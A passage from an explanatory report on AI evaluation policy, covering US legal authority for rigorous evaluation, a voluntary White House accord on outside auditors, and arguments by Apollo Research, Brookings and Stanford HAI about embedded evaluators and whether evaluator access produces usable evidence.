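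Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing American law on performance measurement, evidence-based policymaking and procurement already provides the authority for more rigorous evaluation. A government department could, for instance, refuse to consider a benchmark score from a supplier that won't provide the raw outputs.

Evaluators have an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, but NPR reported in September 2026 that they still had no uniform set of rules. That month, six companies signed an accord at the White House promising to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The promise is voluntary and concerns their safety practices.

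Much of the discussion since then has been about access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final checkpoint will miss dangers that arise earlier in development, as in the Hugging Face attack. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit from the proposal, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

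Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that evaluators' access produces useful results. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* gives three questions that apply here: what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. An embedded evaluator might read every internal document and then publish one sentence saying it found no serious problems. Readers would know that it had access, but not what it tested or what evidence connected the tests to the claim. If the details must stay confidential, as the companies' positions on publication rights suggest some will, a second evaluator with the same access could repeat the work and report whether it got the same result.
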